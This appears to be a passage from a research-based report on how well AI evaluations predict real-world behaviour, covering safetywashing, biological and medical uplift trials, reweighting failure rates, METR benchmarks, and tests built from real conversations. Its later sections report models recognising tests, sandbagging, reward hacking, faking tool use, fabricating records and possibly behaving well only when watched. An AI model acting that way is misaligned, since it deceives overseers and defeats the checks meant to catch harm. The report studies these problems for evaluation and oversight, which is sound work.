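A brief by Salaudeen and colleagues uses the example of GPQA, a respected set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer only about 65% of them correctly. The brief considers three claims someone might make about a model with a high score.

The narrowest claim based on a GPQA score is that the model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Salaudeen and colleagues find that GPQA mostly supports this claim, because experts wrote the questions and the results carry over to other graduate-level tests. A wider claim, that the model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields, would need evidence from other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and from open-ended questions. They find the widest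 claim, that the model has general reasoning ability, largely unsupported. It would need, among other things, tests of different kinds of reasoning, comparison with established measures, and success on problems outside science.

The ratings are subjective, as the brief acknowledges, and another reader might accept the second claim on less evidence. But the analysis shows what evidence each claim lacks, and the same approach works for the crisis test. To go from "gives good replies in these simulated conversations" to "is safe with users in crisis", an evaluator could add conversations about other conditions and check whether the scores agree with clinicians' ratings of real conversations.

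A safety score can also rise for reasons unrelated to safety work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named this problem "safetywashing" in a paper of that title. They combined each model's results on standard benchmarks into a single capability score, then checked how closely safety scores followed it across dozens of models. Many safety benchmarks, though not all, followed it closely. A developer could therefore improve its scores on those benchmarks just by building a more capable model, and present the result as progress on safety.

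A benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate closely with capability. More capable models may really be less likely to repeat common misconceptions, for example, and users benefit from that whatever the cause. But the correlation undermines the claim that a developer's safety work made the difference. Greater capability can also increase risk. Yu and colleagues observe that GPT-5 outperforms GPT-2 in knowledge and coherence but may be less safe, because it could help with weapon design in ways that GPT-2 can't.

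The 2024 correlations come from models that are now several generations old, and the pattern can change when developers train refusals separately from other skills. In the 2025 comparison by Bowen and colleagues, two OpenAI models with about the same knowledge of dangerous chemistry complied with dangerous requests at very different rates, so the compliance score measured something beyond that knowledge. Two models are too few to retest the correlation. Artificial Analysis now plots both its safety index and refusal rates against model intelligence, which allows a similar check on 2026 models.

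### What an imperfect measure can still do

Imperfect tests may still be useful. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too heavy still shows which of two people weighs more. Similarly, safety scores may rank models correctly even if they are poor estimates of how often each model causes harm.

There is some evidence that models' rankings on a test carry over to production. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes evaluations as proxies, since nobody can test a model in every possible situation, and reports a study of how often models respect warnings. Some models behaved differently in production than in comparable test cases, but those that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production. The post gives no figures for how strong this tendency was, and OpenAI was evaluating its own test, so the study is encouraging evidence about one kind of behaviour but doesn't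 justify trusting rankings in general.

A scale that adds two kilograms to everyone still ranks people correctly by weight. The error in a refusal rate varies between models, so Model C can beat Model D on refusals and do far worse with people in crisis. The error is likely to grow if only one developer trains its models to do well on the measure. mpathic's results also suggest that a single ranking can hide differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score in suicide-risk conversations and GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful responses, but no model led on every dimension.

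A test also becomes less useful for comparing models once nearly all of them do well on it. AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, a Stanford page about a test of 995 adversarial prompts, lists results for 81 models and marks the test as saturated. The prompts come from old conversations in which people attacked earlier models, so a high score now mostly shows that a model resists attacks developers have known about for years. A new model that failed the test would still deserve attention.

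A test for finding faults can meet a much lower standard than one for ranking models because, as with red-teaming, a single failure is enough to show a fault. OpenAI uses AI agents to search for failures. The agents change the task and try again after each attempt, and they have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. When a finding exposes a gap in its existing tests, OpenAI checks the finding and builds a fixed test for that failure, which it can run on later models.

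## From what a model can do to what people do with it

Testing a model alone leaves out the work a user would have to do. The evaluator writes a clear question that includes all the relevant facts, and nobody has to understand the reply or act on it. A real user has to describe the problem, notice when an answer is wrong, and carry out the advice. People can therefore do much worse with a model than the model does by itself, though they can also do better, for instance by catching its errors.

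An uplift trial compares how often people succeed at a task with the model and how often a control group succeeds with the tools they would otherwise have:

risk ratio = success rate with the model / success rate without it

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means people succeeded twice as often with it. The ratio depends on who takes part, since a model may tell a beginner things that an expert already knows. It also depends on what the control group can use, because good alternatives leave less for the model to add. And it depends on which outcome counts as success, called the endpoint, which could be a written plan or a finished experiment. The trial also needs enough participants to have adequate statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists.

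### The Virology Capabilities Test

Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and three other institutions built the Virology Capabilities Test to find out whether models can help with practical laboratory problems. A typical question describes an experiment that went wrong and asks for the most likely cause. According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. The latest models score between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

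The experts' low score doesn't show how often they fail at problems in the laboratory, because they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues. The scoring is also strict, since a full mark requires picking out every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10. Suppose that every list had five statements and that test-takers, including o3, judged each one independently. The experts' 22.1% would then mean getting about 74% of the statements right, and o3's 43.8% would mean about 85%. The model would still be ahead, but by much less than the doubled score suggests.

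The test also covers only part of what misuse would require. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, notes that the questions leave out explicitly hazardous material and that the test measures virology knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The developer dropped the 172 questions that require images, so its scores are not comparable with scores on the whole test.

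*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used the same written test to measure uplift. Novices who could only search the internet scored 5.1%. Novices with access to several models scored 27.7%, slightly above the experts' 22.2%.

But the novices did worse than o3 alone, even though o3 was one of the models they could use. Most people with access to models tried to verify the answers, and Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Deferring helps only when the model is more reliable than the person. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

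Across all eight sets of tasks, the paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The written tests had only ten participants, who alternated between working with and without models. This removes differences in ability from the comparison, but ten people are too few to represent novices in general.

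In one of the eight, a long virology task, the control group scored 58.2% and the group with models scored 53.4%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they think this meant participants had to read for the answer rather than search for it. If so, the models had less to add. On another test, Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. A few participants had found the questions online, so the higher score may not show that people improved on a model's work.

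### A randomised trial in the laboratory

Answering questions on a screen is still different from doing the work in a laboratory. In a post for METR (2026), one of the researchers behind a much larger trial writes that they wanted to find out whether novices could use AI to perform laboratory tasks they could not otherwise perform.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together represent the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and nobody helped them.

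The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their safety classifiers, so the study did not test the public products. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group, so the training cannot explain a difference between the groups. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

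The researchers preregistered completion of all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) as their primary endpoint. Few people in either group completed all three. The P-value in the table is the chance of seeing a difference at least this favourable to the models if the models had no effect.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
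| Cell culture alone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The trial found no uplift on the core tasks, but nine successes among 153 people are too few to rule it out. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They later calculated that, given the control group's low success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A doubling would have produced nine or ten successes in the group with models, compared with about five if the models had no effect.

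The cell culture results look better for the models, but they don't prove uplift either. The difference among all participants is just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The difference among regular attenders is significant, but that comparison excludes people who dropped out, possibly for different reasons in each group. Testing several tasks and counting participants in two ways also makes it more likely that one favourable P-value would occur by chance.

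The researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. Given the assumptions of the analysis, there is a 95% probability that the true factor lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), a range that runs from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. They put the probability that models help at all at 85.5%.

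Progress through the tasks also suggests a modest benefit. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. But these results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task has already completed the earlier ones.

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a post by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, concludes that the models probably had no large effect but showed signs of helping modestly. This seems a fair reading for these models and these participants. Subject experts and skilled forecasters in a companion study had expected a much larger effect, predicting that 12% of the control group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks.

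### What the trial leaves open

The effect may have been small because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to convey in text, such as keeping samples sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Bad advice from the models may also have limited the effect. In the cloning task, they often suggested incorrect sequences and reagents. Hindustan Times quotes Joe Torres, one of the researchers, as saying that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and also found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary by Homeland Security News Wire.

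These explanations lead to different expectations about newer models. A better score on a written test may change little in the laboratory if the main obstacle was a lack of practical skill, but a model that makes fewer mistakes could help much more if it was wrong answers. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have risen since the trial, in which GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models released in 2026, so it is unclear how the small effect would change with newer models.

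The participants may also not have made full use of the models. Although models can interpret photographs of an experiment, 40% of the people with access never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Using the models more may not be enough if novices cannot tell which answers to trust.

This is also why a result for novices is weak evidence about people with some training. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can ask more precise questions and recognise wrong answers. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or experts.

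The trial was easier than real misuse would be in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask participants to join the tasks into one continuous project. It was harder in other ways, because participants had only eight weeks and could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

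### Anthropic's uplift trials

Anthropic has reported larger effects in its own trials. Bengio and colleagues describe a trial in which models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help, compared with internet access alone, on tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues say that Anthropic's trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

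Both sets of results could be right. Anthropic's tasks were proxies for acquiring a weapon, whereas Hong and colleagues measured hands-on work in a laboratory they had already equipped. A model could help a lot with Anthropic's tasks and only a little with the laboratory work. The large uplift Zhang and colleagues found on written tasks fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because their questions and participants differed from those in the other studies.

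Small samples are another reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. In a group of five, one extra success raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. A small trial can still detect a very large effect, but it gives only a rough estimate of that effect's size.

Anthropic still cites such trials. In a reply to a critic, reprinted by Zvi Mowshowitz, chief executive Dario Amodei justifies the company's strong biological safeguards by citing "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and possible misuse attempts that it has blocked. He also says that the safeguards turn away legitimate biologists and that competitors use this as a selling point against Anthropic. This commercial disadvantage makes it less likely that the company is exaggerating the danger for profit. But Amodei doesn't say which models the trials tested, how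 many people took part or how large the effects were, so his remark cannot show whether 2026 models provide more uplift than their predecessors.

A developer does not need proof of uplift to justify safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Hong and colleagues' result would not rule out such help either, since their interval extends to more than a doubling.

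### People using medical chatbots

In medicine, the hope is that models will give people useful advice when no doctor is available. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read a description of someone with a health problem and imagined being that person. They then chose a level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named conditions that might explain the symptoms.

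The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, often the National Health Service's. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

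When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models nearly always named a relevant condition. The table shows how much this rate fell when people were involved.

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% on average |
| Somewhere in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
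| In the participant's final answer | Below 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants with models (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The models alone chose the right care in 56.3% of cases. The people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group. So even the models' near-perfect performance at naming conditions was a poor guide to whether they would recommend the right care.

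Some of the loss occurred because people did not tell the model enough. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to suggest.

People lost more of the relevant conditions when they had to choose among the models' suggestions. On average, the models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so their selection was only slightly more accurate than the full set of suggestions. Comparing the last two rows of the table suggests that at most about half of the conversations that mentioned a relevant condition led to one in the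 final answer.

The models made mistakes too. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model correctly advised one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Someone with no medical training has little chance of knowing which advice to follow.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and people. A response counted as correct if it included any condition from the doctors' list, so longer answers had more chances to match, and participants' answers were short. The scoring would not explain why people with models did worse than the control group, since the same rule applied to both.

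Even people with medical knowledge can fail to benefit much from a capable model. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI system alone. In another study they cite, doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one.

### Can cheaper tests predict the gap?

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues also checked whether other tests would have predicted their results. They took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how participants performed. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer.

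The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, prompted to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people using the same models. Their success in a scenario also did not predict whether real people would succeed in it. Simulated users can test longer conversations, as Anthropic's design advice recommends, but these results suggest that they describe their symptoms too well, or use the advice too easily, to represent the public.

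The trial took place in 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models may be better at asking for missing information, which would address part of the problem. The participants were also not ill, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or panic and leave more out. The scenarios covered common conditions, so the results might differ for rarer ones.

Evidence from outside such trials also shows failures that benchmark scores did not reveal. Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. In another, models with strong benchmark results produced clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. These studies show that the problem extends beyond ten invented scenarios. But they count faulty responses, not harm to patients, and Bengio and colleagues' summary does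 not compare the responses with what people would have found or done without a model. That comparison would require a control group, as in the trial by Bean and colleagues.

### Which way the error runs

In the medical trial, the models' scores when tested alone overstated their benefit to the public. People using a model named a relevant condition less than half as often as the models did alone, and would have done better with their usual sources. The gap was smaller for choosing the right care, but people using a model still did no better than the control group did without one.

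In biology, whether a test overstates or understates the danger depends on what it is used to predict. Someone who used the Virology Capabilities Test to predict what novices would achieve in a laboratory in mid-2025 would probably have overestimated the danger. The test gave a broadly correct indication of whether novices could answer expert-level questions with a model's help. Although no published trial settles the question, the test could understate the danger from a trained user with a 2026 model, because that user may catch the errors that defeated novices and can do practical work that the test does not measure.

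The medical result therefore doesn't justify discounting every capability score by the same amount. The consequences of a wrong estimate also differ. If people overestimate a medical chatbot, patients may follow bad advice. Overestimating biological danger may shut biologists out of a useful tool, but underestimating it could be far worse.

Developers also have good reason to close the gap between what models can do and what people achieve with them. A medical chatbot would be more useful if it asked patients for missing details and made its best suggestion easier to recognise. The same improvements could help a novice in a laboratory, so uplift could increase even if the model's score on a virology test stayed the same.

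## Whether behaviour in a test carries over to real use

A test can include real users and still leave out much of what people do with a model. If the model fails more often at some uses than at others, its overall failure rate depends on how common each use is, and a test rarely has the same mix of uses as the product.

### A different mix of uses

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask when researchers can apply an experimental result to a different population, a problem they call transportability. In one of their examples, a trial in Los Angeles estimates the effect of a treatment for each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall effect there may differ. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, researchers can estimate the overall effect in New York by weighting the Los Angeles effect for each age group by that group's share of New York's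 population and adding the results.

The same reweighting works for a model's failures:

R = Σₖ rₖ sₖ

Here R is the overall failure rate in use, rₖ is the failure rate for one kind of use, and sₖ is that kind's share of all use. Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of short chats, 2% of long chats and 5% of agent tasks, in which it works through many steps with tools. The table shows how R changes with the mix of uses.

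| Kind of use | Failure rate | Share of the test | Share of a consumer app | Share of a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chats | 0.1% | 90% | 70% | 10% |
| Long chats | 2% | 9% | 28% | 20% |
| Agent tasks | 5% | 1% | 2% | 70% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **0.32%** | **0.73%** | **3.91%** |

The same model fails about 12 times as often in the coding agent as in the test. A developer who knows the product's mix of uses can correct for this but may have little data on the uses that matter most. With the test's mix, 10,000 conversations include only 100 agent tasks and about five failures among them, and the estimate for the coding agent depends almost entirely on those tasks.

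The correction also assumes that each kind of use has the same failure rate in the test as in real life. Pearl and Bareinboim show how such an assumption can fail by replacing age with language proficiency. Proficiency doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers reach a given level of proficiency at a younger age, equally proficient people in the two cities differ in age and may respond differently.

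"Long chat" could be a similar stand-in. Suppose the invented model fails in 1% of long chats on routine subjects and 6% of long chats with users in distress. If distressed users account for a fifth of the long chats in the test, the failure rate for long chats is 2%, as in the table. If they account for three-fifths of the long chats in the consumer app, the long-chat failure rate there is 4%, and the app's overall failure rate is 1.29% instead of 0.73%. The developer could still underestimate the app's failure rate in this way even if it measured the share of long chats perfectly.

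Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that statistics on the two populations are not enough to determine whether a correction is valid, because that depends on why the populations differ. They also consider a treatment that changes the variable used for weighting. Similarly, a better agent may change the mix of tasks because people give it more agent tasks, and the shares measured with the old model would then be wrong for the new one.

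They observe that researchers are more willing to list threats to validity than to state the assumptions a result depends on, because stating an assumption invites criticism. In a safety evaluation, that criticism would be useful. If a developer states that it expects long chats in real use to fail as often as the ones in its test, it can check this after release.

### How test tasks differ from real work

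The assumption that behaviour in a test carries over to real use may well fail for agent tasks. METR's time horizons, which express a model's ability in hours of human work, come largely from such tasks. METR makes its tasks self-contained and well specified so that they are fair to both models and people, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with existing code. It therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. On a handful of real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

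METR has also listed five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. Nathan Witkin quotes them in *Against the METR graph* to argue against the benchmark. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the task can be. The model never works with or against other agents. Few tasks require the model to use a limited resource sparingly, very few penalise a single mistake, and the environment usually changes only when the model acts.

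These differences can lead a test to overstate some risks and understate others. In a real attack on a company, one clumsy step might alert the defenders, so a test that allows mistakes may overstate what an attacker could achieve with the model. But an agent that tidies up a customer's database can do serious damage with one mistake, and such a test may understate that risk.

METR rated its longer tasks on 16 features it calls messiness factors. The average task had about three of them and none had more than eight, while METR thinks writing a good research paper would have at least nine. Models did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict. Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and he thinks METR should have made this its main result. But METR found that success rates were rising about as fast on the messier tasks as on the others, which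 supports using the benchmark to follow progress, though not to predict how often a model will succeed at an ordinary job.

Witkin also criticises METR's tasks and its human timings. About a third of the tasks in the collection that supplies most of METR's longer ones have public solutions, so models may have seen the answers in training. They wouldn't have that advantage on new work. METR also had only about three successful human attempts per task. It recruited people mainly through its staff's professional network and paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work, though it also paid bonuses for speed.

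Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. The timing problems affect how many hours a task counts for, not whether the model completed it. One of the main contributors to the time horizon work, writing for METR, also argues that random errors in the timings barely affect the long-run trend, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. He concedes that most of the longest tasks have no human timings. Witkin's case is therefore stronger against reading the time horizon as hours of real work than against comparing two models on the same tasks, although leaked answers could distort that comparison too.

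Training may widen the gap further. The same METR author notes that developers can train models on any task a program can grade, and that they do so extensively. Models may therefore be better at these tasks than at other work of similar difficulty.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) measured how much automatic scoring leaves out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects, and its code passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. The researchers then read 15 of the submissions and judged that none could be added to the project without changes. Only four of those 15 had passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, on tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours.

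That was a small sample, and the researchers did the judging themselves. In a larger comparison, METR (2026) recruited four people who maintain projects in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding tasks. They reviewed 296 solutions from five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass the automatic tests. The estimate adjusts for the maintainers' inconsistency, because they accepted only 68% of the human solutions that the projects had adopted.

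METR does not treat the result as a limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt and, unlike a human developer, no chance to respond to comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its successors may do better.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI explains that developers often write tests for one particular solution, and those tests can reject a correct solution that works differently. METR's maintainers looked for this problem in 27 issues and found it in one, so it probably explains little of the gap in METR's study.

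In METR's comparison, maintainers often rejected code that worked but was hard to read or ignored the project's conventions. An attacker who needs a program to do damage once has little reason to care about either. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a model will help less with everyday software work than its benchmark score suggests, but much weaker evidence that it will help less with an attack.

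### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Even perfectly realistic tasks would mislead an evaluator if the model recognised the test and behaved differently as a result. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used three measures of whether OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognised tests. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it to classify each one as a test or ordinary use. One monitor checked the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend). Another checked for "metagaming" (reasoning about how the model is overseen). The tests included some for scheming (secretly working against the developer's or user's aims) and for reward hacking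 (getting a high score through an unintended shortcut).

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench coding tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME mathematics problems | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

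The first column shows that GPT-5.2 can almost always tell tests from ordinary use when asked, often by relying on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It may not notice unless asked, and recognising a mathematics exam may not change how it solves the problems. The middle column is a poor guide to what the model could recognise, because the model mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of the reward-hacking transcripts, although the separate copy classified every one as a test.

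This makes it hard to interpret low rates of stated awareness in other studies. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for example, reports on six openly available models that answered prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and no more than 0.2% showed explicit awareness or a change of strategy because of it. The models may rarely have suspected a test, or they may have suspected one without writing it down.

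An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of conversations that it recognises as tests and in 2% of all others. If it recognises 90% of the test conversations, the evaluator measures a rate of 0.29%, about a seventh of the rate in real use. If the model also says that it suspects a test in a tenth of the conversations it recognises, and the evaluator discards those, the measured rate rises only to 0.31%.

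On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic explains that a worrying transcript from its own audits matters for deployment only if a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and the model would behave the same way there. It chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model did not say it was being tested, but acknowledges that this is far from enough.

Evaluators have also tried making the tests more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirk and colleagues on agents built with Google's Gemini. With more realistic surroundings and fewer nudges to misbehave, measured sabotage fell to near zero. The less realistic version produced the worse behaviour, whereas people usually worry that a model behaves better in a test than elsewhere. The model may have been playing along with an obviously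 staged scene, or the nudges may have caused most of the sabotage. Because the result combines both changes, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

More realistic surroundings don't always stop a model from recognising a test. The same paper distinguishes awareness of being tested that comes from an unconvincing simulation from awareness that comes from the task itself. A fuller set of files and tools can help with the first kind, but not when the task offers the model an opportunity so convenient that it would look like a test in any setting.

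A model that recognises a capability evaluation could also do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. An evaluator might then conclude from the low score that the model lacks a dangerous skill. Real inability or poor elicitation could produce the same score, so the evaluator needs other evidence to tell the three causes apart, such as the model's performance on similar work in ordinary use.

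Anthropic addressed both problems in its August 2026 Risk Report, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes through claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models have strong covert capabilities, because they are bad at reasoning without leaving visible traces and at hiding their actions. It also thinks evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessments of alignment.

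Mowshowitz thinks the models probably lack strong covert capabilities for now, but he points out that the evidence comes from evaluations, where a model that could hide its abilities might do so. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the models did have such capabilities. Mowshowitz also expects evaluation awareness to do more damage than Anthropic allows, especially if a model is dangerously misaligned. This seems right, since such a model would have the most to gain from behaving well in tests.

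He agrees that a model that consciously sandbagged would probably get caught over time. He is less confident that underperformance from a lack of motivation would be caught, and he believes this already happens to some extent. A model can put in less effort without reasoning about deceiving anyone, in which case a monitor that looks for such reasoning would find nothing.

Anthropic considers severe misalignment across a broad range of situations very unlikely, but is less confident in ruling out misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Mowshowitz objects that a model might be misaligned only when it is confident that it is not being tested. No number of tests that the model can recognise would rule this out. He gives more weight to trial use inside the company, provided that people monitor it properly.

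### Tests built from real use

Evaluators can build tests from real conversations instead of inventing realistic scenarios. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. AI graders then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the conversations were a random sample of eligible traffic, they roughly matched the mix of real uses and needed no reweighting.

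The replayed conversations also looked much less like tests. In the same experiment, GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of them as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for ordinary use. Some of those ordinary conversations came from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The method also produces forecasts that developers can check. Williams and colleagues ran the same graders on each model's real conversations after its release, and analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four GPT-5-series releases. They compared their forecasts with those from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. OpenAI says that many of its usual tests draw on real traffic, but prompts chosen because they caused misbehaviour are not a representative sample.

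When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replayed conversations correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 12 of the 13 cases that allowed a comparison, while Challenging Prompts did so in 7. The predicted frequencies were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones, which is close enough to tell a common problem from a rare one but not to estimate its frequency precisely.

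For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered in advance the hypothesis that their method would beat a simpler forecast, which assumed that the frequency of misbehaviour would not change from one model to the next. The results did not support the hypothesis. The method was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. However, it had a smaller error in 8 of the 11 cases where the frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

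Williams and colleagues' largest error was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

The paper traces the errors to two sources, one for each part of the reweighting formula. Old conversations may have a different mix from new ones, which makes the shares wrong. The software that generates the test replies may differ from the product, which makes the failure rates wrong even for identical conversations. Most of the largest errors came from this difference in software. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Tests that use real conversations can therefore still mismeasure failure rates if the model runs in different software from the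 product.

Agreement between the forecast and the later measurement is also limited evidence, because the same graders produced both. If they miss a subtle kind of deception, they will miss it both before and after release, so the two figures can match while both are too low. The study also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and developers who build on OpenAI's models, so a forecast for ChatGPT may not hold in those cases.

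Agents are harder to test in this way. A coding agent may call its tools hundreds of times, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. They then showed a judge a real continuation and a simulated one, and asked which was real. At first the judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

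*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a similar comparison for tests that pick up where a real agent session stopped. A judge sees a continued session and a real one, and chooses the more realistic one. Because some real sessions look more staged than others, the researchers also compare each continuation with the session it came from, to see whether the test made the session less realistic. A third of the real sessions in the comparison contain misbehaviour, so the judge can't pick out the tests just by noticing that something went wrong.

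Most outside researchers have no access to a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried their method on WildChat, the public collection that Yu and colleagues used to estimate how common different requests are. The method correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its predicted frequencies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used OpenAI's own recent data. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, before people used agents much, so it is probably less useful for predicting how agents behave.

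Old conversations contain few examples of uses that earlier models did not allow. If a new model gains access to email or can work unattended for a day, users will make requests that do not appear in those conversations. Attackers will also change their approach. Tests built from past use work well for estimating everyday failures in a familiar product, but evaluators still need to invent tests for new abilities and determined misuse.

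### When agents in a test reached real systems

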